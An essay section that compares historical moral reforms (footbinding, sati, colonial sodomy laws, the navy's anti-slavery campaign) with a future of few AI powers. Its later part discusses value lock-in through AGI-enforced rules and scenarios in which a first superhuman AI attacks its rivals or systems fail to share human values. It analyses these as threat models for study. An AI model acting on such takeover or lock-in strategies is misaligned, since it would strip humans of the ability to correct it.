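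Other researchers think campaigners get too much credit. According to Jiao's review of *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that industrialisation ended footbinding in the villages. In their account, binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and factory goods made that work worthless. Their interviews with rural women support this: girls who earned money from handwork had about twice the odds of having bound feet. A later analysis of mostly the same interviews, with more controls, found a much weaker link. It also found that girls who knew about the government's ban were no less likely to have been bound. The campaign probably mattered more in the cities, where campaigners held their meetings and footbinding declined first, while factory cloth may have mattered more in the countryside.

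Either way, much of the pressure came from abroad. Missionaries started the societies, imported yarn undercut the handwork, and military defeats made Chinese reformers anxious about how foreigners saw their country. But no foreign government ordered China to stop, and the change depended on decisions by millions of families.

### Widow-burning

The ban on sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, is closer to what defenders of a single power have in mind. In December 1829 William Bentinck, the British governor-general of India, outlawed the practice in Bengal without giving the people he governed a vote. Madras and Bombay soon followed.

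Indians were already arguing about widow burning before Bentinck banned it. The Bengali reformer Rammohun Roy had published tracts since 1818 to show that Hindu scripture did not require widows to burn. Conservative Hindus petitioned against the ban and appealed to the Privy Council in London, which rejected their case in 1832. Roy had gone to England partly to oppose them. But he had advised Bentinck against an outright ban and wanted officials to obstruct the practice gradually. Indian critics helped make the ban defensible, but it was Bentinck who decided to impose it.

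British rule had also helped to legitimise widow-burning. From 1813 the colonial government told its officials to permit burnings that were voluntary and consistent with scripture, so a magistrate's presence could look like approval. Bentinck's ban partly corrected his own government's earlier policy.

A determined government can stop a rare and visible act much more easily than one on which most families think their children's future depends, which is why Bentinck could suppress widow burning and the Manchus could not suppress footbinding. Officials in Bengal counted several hundred burnings a year, held in public with a pyre and usually a crowd. Footbinding went on in private, in most homes in China. Mackie makes a similar point about female genital mutilation, which in 1996 persisted in parts of Africa despite legal bans.

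### When a dominant power exports an error

The colonial government that banned widow-burning also made sex between men a crime. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code of 1860 punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life in prison. *British Colonialism and the Criminalization of Homosexuality* (Han and O'Mahoney, 2014) describes two motives. British officials feared that soldiers and administrators without wives would turn to sodomy in India, and they wanted to bring local customs into line with Christianity.

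The law spread largely by copying. Colonial magistrates were often inexperienced and had few legal resources, so they used existing codes as models, mainly India's and Queensland's code of 1899. Ghana's law came by another route, traced by Outright International, which campaigns for LGBT rights. A British jurist named Wright drafted a code for Jamaica. The chief justice of St Lucia based his own code of 1889 on it, and Joseph Hutchinson used the St Lucia version for the Gold Coast in 1892. After the Gold Coast became independent as Ghana, it kept the provision in its code of 1960. Probably few people in West Africa had any say in the rule.

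Han and O'Mahoney studied 185 countries and found that former British colonies were much more likely than other countries to have laws against homosexual conduct, even after controlling for many other differences. O'Mahoney, in *The Criminalization of Homosexuality in Colonial History*, writes that past British rule is the best single predictor of whether a country has such a law. But Britain didn't invent the prohibition. Our World in Data's *Same-sex sexual acts legal* (2026) notes that most of the world's countries have banned homosexual acts at some time.

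Some scholars make the stronger claim that British rule left its colonies more hostile to homosexuality, which made repeal harder. Han and O'Mahoney found the evidence for this inconclusive at best. Among colonies that had laws against homosexuality, British ones were not systematically slower than others to repeal them. The damage seems to come from how hard any such law is to repeal. If so, a dominant power can do lasting harm just by passing a bad law in many places at once, even if it is not unusually bigoted.

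France's penal code of 1791 left out sodomy between consenting adults in private, and Napoleon's conquests and the French Empire spread that code. Yet Napoleon also restored slavery in 1802. Britain was ahead of France on the slave trade but well behind it on decriminalising sodomy, so a world that had followed either country on everything would have got one of the two wrong.

When Parliament legalised sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, it could not repeal the bans Britain had introduced in India, Ghana and many other colonies that were by then independent. In 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May said she deeply regretted both the laws and the "legacy of discrimination, violence and death", as the University of Hong Kong reports in an article on Han and O'Mahoney's later book. By then some people in the former colonies regarded the laws as their own. After a court in Trinidad and Tobago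 struck down that country's law, which British administrators had introduced, an Anglican bishop there denounced the ruling and called May's comments a form of "neo-colonialism", according to The Conversation's *How Britain's colonial legacy still affects LGBT politics around the world*.

India's courts legalised homosexual acts in 2009, restored the ban in 2013 and struck it down in 2018. Han and O'Mahoney counted 76 countries that criminalised such acts in 2011, and *Pride Month*, published in June 2026 by ILGA World, a federation of LGBTI organisations, counts 65 members of the United Nations that do. In 2025 the number rose for the first time in almost a decade. GCN's *Number of countries criminalising same-sex acts grew for first time* attributes the rise to Trinidad and Tobago, which reversed its decriminalisation, and Burkina Faso, which passed its first law of this kind. Burkina Faso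 is a former French colony, so governments evidently can adopt these laws without having inherited them from Britain.

### What happened to the people the navy freed

Britain's antislavery campaign harmed people, including some of those it rescued. The treaties that let the navy seize slave ships also let local governments bind the freed captives to apprenticeships. According to the New Left Review article on Huzzey's book, officials in Cuba and Brazil treated these people as a kind of state property, little better off than slaves.

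By 1845 the mixed commission court in Rio de Janeiro had freed nearly 5,000 Africans on these terms. The treaties set no penalty for a government that mistreated the people freed. In November 1843 the British commissioner complained of cruelty to apprentices in the city's House of Correction, and Brazil replied almost two years later, after the court had closed. In 1850 some of the apprentices there wrote to the British consul, Robert Hesketh, that they had served nineteen years instead of the required fourteen. They asked whether they were to remain slaves until death, and Hesketh filed the letter.

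Freed captives in the British colony of Sierra Leone also served apprenticeships. Afterwards, those who looked for work outside the colony risked being enslaved again. In December 1844 Tom Peters, William Mering and John Sharp told a magistrate in Freetown that slave traders had sent them to sea twice. After the navy freed them the first time, they had gone to trade and farm in neighbouring territories, where local people seized them and sold them to a Spanish dealer. A British warship happened to catch the ship carrying them and 345 others.

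Commodore William Jones went to the coast to demand redress. In February 1845 he landed at Gallinas with 286 men and burned a trader's depot and three towns. Three local people died. Jones was punishing rulers who had let traders enslave people who were under British protection, but whole towns suffered. The colony he was defending often relied on rice that slaves had grown in neighbouring states.

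In the worst cases, a legal technicality sent captives back to sea. In 1833 the navy brought a slave ship, the *Maria da Gloria*, to Rio with more than 400 Africans aboard. The court there ruled that it had no authority over a Portuguese ship. The navy then took the ship back across the Atlantic to Freetown, where the court returned it to its owner. It crossed the ocean a third time, to Bahia. Nearly half of the captives died.

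### Lagos and the growth of empire

In December 1851 (1850 according to the New Left Review article), British warships attacked Lagos, one of the main slave ports in West Africa. They drove out its ruler, Kosoko, and restored his rival Akitoye, who signed a treaty against the slave trade. Ten years later, with a British warship offshore, Akitoye's successor ceded the town to Britain. The treaty of cession listed suppressing the slave trade as one of its purposes.

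Britain's attack on Lagos in 1851 is easier to defend than its annexation of Lagos in 1861, because by then Cuba was the only large slave market left across the Atlantic. Britain also wanted to protect a growing trade in palm oil. Ending the slave trade may have been a sincere aim, but it was also a convenient one, since few people in Britain would object to it. Lagos later became part of Nigeria, where colonial rulers introduced a criminal code based on Queensland's. British rule, justified partly by the fight against slavery, therefore also brought laws against homosexuality.

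Other empires adopted the same argument. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his claim to the Congo as a campaign against Arab slave traders, and the European powers met in Brussels in 1889 to coordinate action against the African slave trade. Leopold's officials soon used hostages and mutilation to force Congolese villagers to collect rubber.

According to the New Left Review article, the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society opposed the gunboats, wanted peaceful trade with Africa, and pointed out that the squadron was failing to stop the slave trade. By then the government had its own reasons for opposing slavery, and the abolitionists who had persuaded it could not control how it used their cause.

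Defenders of the campaign reply that critics overlook the captives. Biggar (2024), in *How a narrative of black victimhood and white guilt*, describes HMS *Black Joke*, a former slave ship that the navy captured and put into service. In 1829 its crew chased a much better armed Spanish ship for 31 hours, fought it for 80 minutes and freed 466 people. Two of the crew died of their wounds. Two years later, the crew of the *Black Joke* freed another 496 people. Biggar adds that African traders had been selling captives to foreigners for centuries before Europeans crossed the Atlantic, and he regards the refusal to provide a site for a memorial to the squadron as a distortion of history.

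Biggar's main point is right. However badly Brazil treated its apprentices, the *Black Joke*'s captives had been on their way to plantations where most would have remained slaves for life. The campaign also began decades before Britain wanted much territory in West Africa, which anyone who calls it a mere cover for empire has to explain. But his account mostly ends when the captives are freed, and the harm often came later. A reader can think the campaign did far more good than harm and still worry that the people it harmed had so little power to object. The villagers at Gallinas had no court to which they could take Commodore Jones, though Peters, Mering and Sharp could testify to a magistrate.

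### The cases that go uncounted

| Change | Where it began | Who adopted it first | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the slave trade | Quakers and others in America and Britain | Denmark, Britain, the United States | British pressure, with enforcement by other governments |
| Women's suffrage | Movements in several countries | Small and partly self-governing places | Mostly example and domestic politics; outside rulers in 28 percent of countries |
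| End of footbinding | Missionaries and Chinese reformers | Families who took a pledge | Between families, helped by factory goods |
| Ban on widow-burning | Indian reformers and British critics | The British government in India | Colonial law |
| Laws against homosexuality in British colonies | English law | British India and other colonies | Colonial law and copying |

*Compiled mainly from Teele, Mackie and Han and O'Mahoney.*

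Suffrage shows that a moral correction can spread around the world without a dominant power leading it, and widow-burning shows that a ruler can sometimes impose one. These five cases are enough to disprove a universal rule, but too few to show how often either happens. They also aren't fully independent, because they share some people and methods. American suffragists learned from abolitionists, and Protestant missionaries took part in the campaigns against slavery, widow-burning and footbinding.

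A bigger problem is that people who study moral progress start with famous examples of it, usually including abolition. A list of successes cannot show whether concentrated power is good for moral progress, because it leaves out the cases where a dominant power used the same means to keep a wrong going. Britain should be counted among both the successes and the omitted cases, since its sea power protected the slave trade for much longer than it opposed it.

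Han and O'Mahoney avoided this problem by starting with nearly every country and then checking which had the law. A similar study of dominant powers would list everything they pressed on other societies before anyone judged which items were good or bad. Even that would miss some errors. People today recognise the colonial sodomy laws as a wrong partly because France and other countries did without them. If one power had imposed its law everywhere and never changed its mind, few people might now think it a mistake.

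The opium trade would be on such a list. The Chinese government judged this profitable trade to be wrong and tried to stop it, but Britain, which had the strongest navy in the world, opposed it. In 1839 a Chinese official, Lin Zexu, destroyed more than a thousand tons of opium that British merchants had brought to Canton despite China's ban. Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, sent a fleet to China while he was also pressing much of the Atlantic world to give up the slave trade. China lost the war that followed and then a second one, and by 1860 it had legalised the drug.

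## What the case implies for a world with few AI powers

Britain traded in slaves for more than a century before it turned against the trade. It could change course because no government of 1750 had the means to bind the Parliament of 1807. Politicians died, colonies rebelled, and people who owed the government little formed their own congregations and committees. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could let the very few actors who hold power prevent changes like these.

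A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and the United States and China are the two leading states. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to expect even fewer real powers later. If artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental work people do, took over improving AI, progress could speed up so much that a small lead became decisive. Forethought expects that one country or alliance would then become far more powerful than all the others, even without a coup. A company might end up in the same position. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that whoever controls the first vastly superhuman AI could gradually become something like a world government, because they would decide whose orders the AI obeys.

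### How values could become fixed

Value lock-in means that one set of values becomes fixed for a very long time, so that nobody can correct it. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make this technically possible. AGI could preserve a detailed description of almost any values, the paper argues, and institutions built on AGI could pursue those values for millions of years, plausibly trillions. It defines lock-in as a change after which powerful actors, who might earlier have come to hold many different values, all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Because this definition is based on probability, a locked-in ruler could still be free to change course.

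Forethought describes how a dominant power could make its rules permanent. It would write a constitution and train an AGI to understand and enforce it. It would build police and military machines that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't. It would also keep copies of the original AGI in several places and occasionally reload one to check whether the working systems had drifted from their purpose. If Parliament had protected the planters' property this way in 1750, later members could have debated abolition every year without ever passing it.

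A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it might use that time to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, and then for forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Having several powers doesn't rule out lock-in. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, each power could keep its land and its values indefinitely. That kind of defence could have made it easier for Haiti to protect its freedom, but also for Brazil to protect its slave market.

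*MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that one AI could pull ahead of everyone else so suddenly. It adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That would not help anyone living under a bad regime in the meantime, but the doubt about speed is serious. If several developers kept pace with one another, none of them could lock in the world's values alone.

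Lock-in would change what past moral progress implies about the future. Several leading sea powers came and went before Britain turned against the slave trade. If the first of them had fixed its values permanently, no later power could have replaced it and judged differently. Any dissent would have had to come from powers that existed at the same time.

### A simple model

A small model shows how much those other powers might help. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

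Suppose that *n* powers accept the same wrong, and that each independently turns against it with probability *p*. If the strongest power turns, it makes all the others follow. If a weaker power turns, it prevails over the others with probability *q*. The chance that someone corrects the wrong is then:

*p* + (1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ⁻¹]

The first *p* in the formula is the chance that the strongest power turns, and the rest covers the cases where it doesn't. Each weaker power turns and prevails with probability *pq*, so all *n* − 1 of them fail with probability (1 − *pq*)ⁿ⁻¹. If *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.3 and there are five powers, the four weaker ones all fail 88.5 percent of the time, and at least one succeeds the other 11.5 percent. That success changes the outcome only in the 90 percent of cases where the strongest power has not turned, so the weaker powers add about 10 percentage points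 to the strongest power's 10.

| Number of powers | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.3, with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

*Chance that someone corrects the wrong, when each power has a 0.1 chance of turning against it. Illustrative figures.*

If *q* is zero, extra powers add nothing, because only the strongest can make the others follow.

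The last column assumes that the powers do not judge independently, and that four times out of five a shared blind spot keeps them all from seeing the wrong. Otherwise each turns with probability 0.5, so any single power's overall chance is still 0.1. Ten powers now reach only 0.18, and no number could get past 0.20. The European empires of 1750 were much closer to this column than to the first. AI companies might be too, if they train their systems on similar text, hire from the same universities and sell to the same customers.

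The model also keeps *q* fixed, although dividing power among more states would probably leave each of them weaker. If all the powers are equal, and each has the same chance of getting the others to follow once it rejects the wrong, ten powers are more likely to correct it than one all-powerful state only when that chance is above about 10.5 percent. The threshold is 21 percent for five powers and 51 percent for two. Splitting power *n* ways therefore helps if a dissenter has roughly more than one chance in *n* of getting the others to follow.

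A dissenting power can correct some wrongs within its own borders even if other powers don't follow. New Zealand's women gained the vote regardless of what other countries did. For a wrong like that, ten independent powers give a 65 percent chance that at least one will correct it, even if *q* is zero. The slave trade was different because traders could switch flags, and some future wrongs may resemble it. If AI systems turn out to be capable of suffering and one country bans mistreating them, a company could move its computing to another country.

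Finally, the formula also applies to bad causes. If each power has a one-in-ten chance of taking up a harmful cause, going from one power to ten raises the chance that some harmful cause prevails from 0.10 to 0.32. Having more powers helps only if good causes are more likely to prevail than bad ones, either because more powers take them up or because it is easier to persuade other powers to support them.

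### How many people should share power

A model that treats each state as a single mind leaves out the divisions that mattered inside Britain. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* counts people rather than states. It estimates that between 10,000 and 1 million people should share power over the long-term future if the aim is to get close to the best possible outcome, assuming they differ from each other as much as two randomly chosen living people do.

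The main argument is about rare individuals in an imagined auction of the resources of space, held after AI has made everyone rich. Most bidders want a pleasant life near home and lose interest in distant galaxies. A few, whom the essay calls "bodhisattvas" after the Buddhist term, hold the correct values and want to fill those galaxies with flourishing beings. A few rivals want the same galaxies for something incompatible. The value of the future is then the bodhisattvas' share of what the two groups control.

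Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. Ten powerholders will almost certainly include neither, and the expected value is about 0.1 percent of the maximum. It rises to 9 percent with 1,000 powerholders and 43 percent with 10,000, then levels off at 50 percent, because the number of rivals grows as fast as the number of bodhisattvas. The range for the number of powerholders is so wide because Forethought's estimate of how common bodhisattvas are runs from one person in four to one in a million.

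Having more people also helps when each of them values something only a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on a shared good one-hundredth as much as a dollar spent on their own favourite project. None of them will pay for the shared good alone. But if 200 people agree to contribute a dollar each, each person gives up a dollar for their own project and gets a benefit they value at two dollars. The agreement is worthwhile for everyone in it once more than 100 people join. Forethought guesses that some shared goods would need up to a million people.

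| Effect of adding powerholders | Good or bad | Roughly where it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| A ruler meets equals who disagree | Good | 10 to 100 |
| Someone develops the case for a rare but important value | Good | 10,000 |
| At least one person is committed to the correct values | Good | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Enough people can pay for goods that everyone values a little | Good | 1 million |
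| At least one person is willing to destroy everything | Bad | 100 million |

*Forethought's estimates.*

The last row matters only if one person could do enormous damage alone, for example by setting off a disaster that spreads across the galaxy. Forethought thinks this rather unlikely. When it adds such "destroyers" to the model of rare individuals, adding more powerholders stops helping at about 10,000.

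These numbers come from guesses about quantities nobody has measured, and Forethought says they are very sensitive to those guesses. The estimate also leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it, and Forethought thinks the true optimum is probably higher than its range. The comparison between extremes is more convincing than the range. Going from one ruler to a few thousand gains much more than going from a million to a billion, so Forethought is more worried about a small group using AI to stage a coup than about rising inequality.

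Britain after 1832 had about 800,000 voters, which is within the range. But that number overstates how much they differed, because they were all men with property, and most of the members of Parliament they chose were richer still. Forethought recognises this limit to its model and thinks it is most serious for small groups, such as the staff of one AI company, who would probably have similar backgrounds. Much of the pressure for abolition came from people whom Parliament hardly represented, which suggests that a few powerholders from outside the usual circles may be worth more than many from within them.

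### Buying a correction

If a minority with the right values can trade with everyone else, it doesn't have to defeat them, and Moorhouse and MacAskill place most of their hope in such trade. They doubt that most powerful people would come to hold the correct moral view, even after long reflection. Any objective moral truths would probably strike most people as strange and unappealing, and if there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to end up agreeing. They also think existing agreement is shallower than it looks, partly because people conform under pressure. One of their examples is the countries that gave up slavery because Britain pressed them to.

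They are more optimistic about a world in which a small fraction of people, perhaps as few as one in a million, care about doing what is right and can bargain with the rest. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, for instance, those who cared a lot could pay them to treat such minds better. This bargaining could fail if only a few people hold power, because possibly none of them would hold the correct view. Majority rule could also prevent it by banning things that only a minority values.

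The British indemnity of 1833 was a trade of this kind, since slave owners could take the money without agreeing that slavery was wrong. But such a trade can end a wrong without giving its victims any say in the terms. In 1833 the terms reflected who already had power. The owners, who had votes and friends in Parliament, received the money, while the people they had enslaved had nothing to bargain with and had to serve an apprenticeship.

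Trading with wrongdoers also creates an incentive for threats. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat large numbers of them to extract money from someone who does. They think that even a small number of threats, if carried out, could wipe out much of the value of a future with many bargaining powers. Nobody knows how to rule this out, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem closely.

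### What Britain had that an AI power might lack

The saintly logroll worked on leaders who wanted votes or legitimacy. Governments also needed people to pay taxes, crew ships and put down riots. Forethought warns that even democracies might become autocratic once they no longer need human labour for their economies or armies. A ruler whose machines were loyal to him personally would have much less reason to care about a petition with 1.5 million signatures. He might eventually face no dissent, because he could design new minds to approve of him.

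AI could help dissenters too. Forethought suggests giving citizens wide access to AI advisers and building communication tools that are hard to censor. A movement with such tools might organise much faster than the London committee did, but it would still need people in power to depend on it for something. AI companies have no equivalent of the Dissenting voters whose support politicians needed. Their employees come closest, but they lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work.

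The abolitionists also had time to fail and try again. Parliament repeatedly rejected their bills, and eighty years passed between the founding of the London committee and the end of the trade to Cuba. Forethought discusses an economy that doubles every six months, which would grow a thousandfold in five years, about a quarter of the time Parliament took to adopt abolition. AI might speed up moral thinking as well, and Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine people running billions of simulated reflections on their values. But after 1792, war, fear of revolution and the House of Lords held up abolition, not a lack of arguments, and faster reasoning would not have removed any of those obstacles.

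British pressure worked on Brazil but not on France or the United States, which could retaliate. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could send warships into the other's harbours to make it treat digital minds better. In the model, *q* between them may be close to zero. Smaller countries have some influence because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Forethought thinks this would give them substantial bargaining power early on, while chips were the main bottleneck.

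Enslaved people could fight back, as they did in Saint-Domingue and Jamaica. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much moral progress has come from groups that protested on their own behalf, and that some wrongs have victims who can't. Chickens, for example, can't go on strike. A company might design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, and this could still be wrong. Abolitionists also heard from formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano, who told Granville Sharp about the Zong massacre. Testimony from digital minds would be harder to trust, since a developer could train a system to deny that it suffers or to claim that it does.

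Victims who can't resist might still find defenders, since no slave revolt set off the British abolition movement. But defenders of digital minds or animals would not have the added pressure that later revolts provided.

### One leader or several

Supporters of a single leading power can argue that it would have time to be careful. Forethought suggests that if the United States were far ahead of China, it could slow AI development at a dangerous moment without losing its lead. Two evenly matched countries would find that much harder. A single power could also prevent wars between AI powers and stop others from sheltering a practice it had banned, which Britain managed only slowly despite its command of the sea.

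Some people go further and think that even a world dictator might do well. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought that, in the right conditions, the dictator would work out what is truly valuable and come to want it. Persistent Path-Dependence argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator need never listen to anyone who disagrees. The British ministers who gave in to abolitionists in 1833 and 1838 had to listen, because they could lose their majority.

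The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue for many powers in a draft about what they call the "polarity problem". The powers they have in mind are AI systems themselves. Suppose that each new superhuman AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If there are many systems, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people can form alliances with others. They think having many systems is probably safer, unless the systems fight so much that people die in the crossfire.

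The argument depends on what a minority can achieve. A tenth of the world's AI systems might be enough to protect people who would otherwise have no defenders, but it might do little about a practice that the other nine-tenths could continue. Britain had much more than a tenth of the slave trade, yet when it withdrew in 1807, other carriers replaced nearly all of its voyages.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also try to predict whether there will be one power or many. They assume that the first powerful AI attacks its rivals as soon as it can. It wins if the time it needs to attack is shorter than its head start plus the time a rival needs to build a defence. Suppose it needs 30 days to attack and a rival needs 15 to build a defence. With a head start of 20 days, the first system wins because the rival's defence would not be ready until day 35. With a head start of 10 days, the defence is ready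 on day 25 and both survive.

If governments behaved in a similar way, the long lead that gives one country time to be careful would also make it more likely to end up ruling everyone. Forethought accepts this risk. The single-leader plans it finds most promising all divide power, whether among several companies in the leading country, among allied democracies, or across a fully global project. Britain in 1807 resembled the first of these, since it was a leading state in which no faction fully controlled the others. But a plan for many powers doesn't guarantee good values either. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on worlds with one controlling AI or many, leaves open whether human values could survive in a world with many.

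Forethought also proposes making major laws and institutions expire unless renewed. In 1964, governments set up Intelsat, the first global satellite network, under interim agreements, and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Abolition offers a better example. The American constitution protected slave imports for only twenty years, and Congress banned them as soon as that protection ran out. The constitution set no such limit on slavery itself, and ending it took a war. But expiry can also weaken a correction. Britain's right to search Brazilian ships lapsed in 1845, and within three years the slave trade to Brazil had reached a record.

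### Companies and governments in 2026

Events in 2026 offer only a limited test of how AI powers respond to one another, because they mostly concern the dangers of AI, and a company or government that makes AI safer also protects itself. In 1807, by contrast, Parliament gave up profits for the sake of people in Africa who could not harm Britain. Cooperation on AI safety is therefore weak evidence that AI powers would give up something valuable for someone else's benefit.

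In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Defenders of the slave trade reasoned similarly when they warned that France would take over whatever trade Britain gave up. If one company stops alone, a competitor may build the dangerous system instead.

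In September Anthropic made a less demanding promise, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). In this case a rival followed without any coercion. Outside evaluators resemble the naval officers who searched foreign ships, since both inspect something they don't own. But Britain's search rights rested on treaties, while a company can withdraw a pledge by itself, as Anthropic had done in February.

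The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

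Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision AI makes and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also includes the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, on the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI.

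Both countries had their own reasons to want these agreements, and neither forced the other into them. Where their interests conflict, pressure has worked less well. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chip technology days before the summit, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's position looks more like France's in 1845, when France could make Britain back down, than Brazil's in 1850.

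The agreements may still become stronger. Britain's first search treaties were weak too, and it took more than twenty years to strengthen them. Governments may not have as much time with AI.
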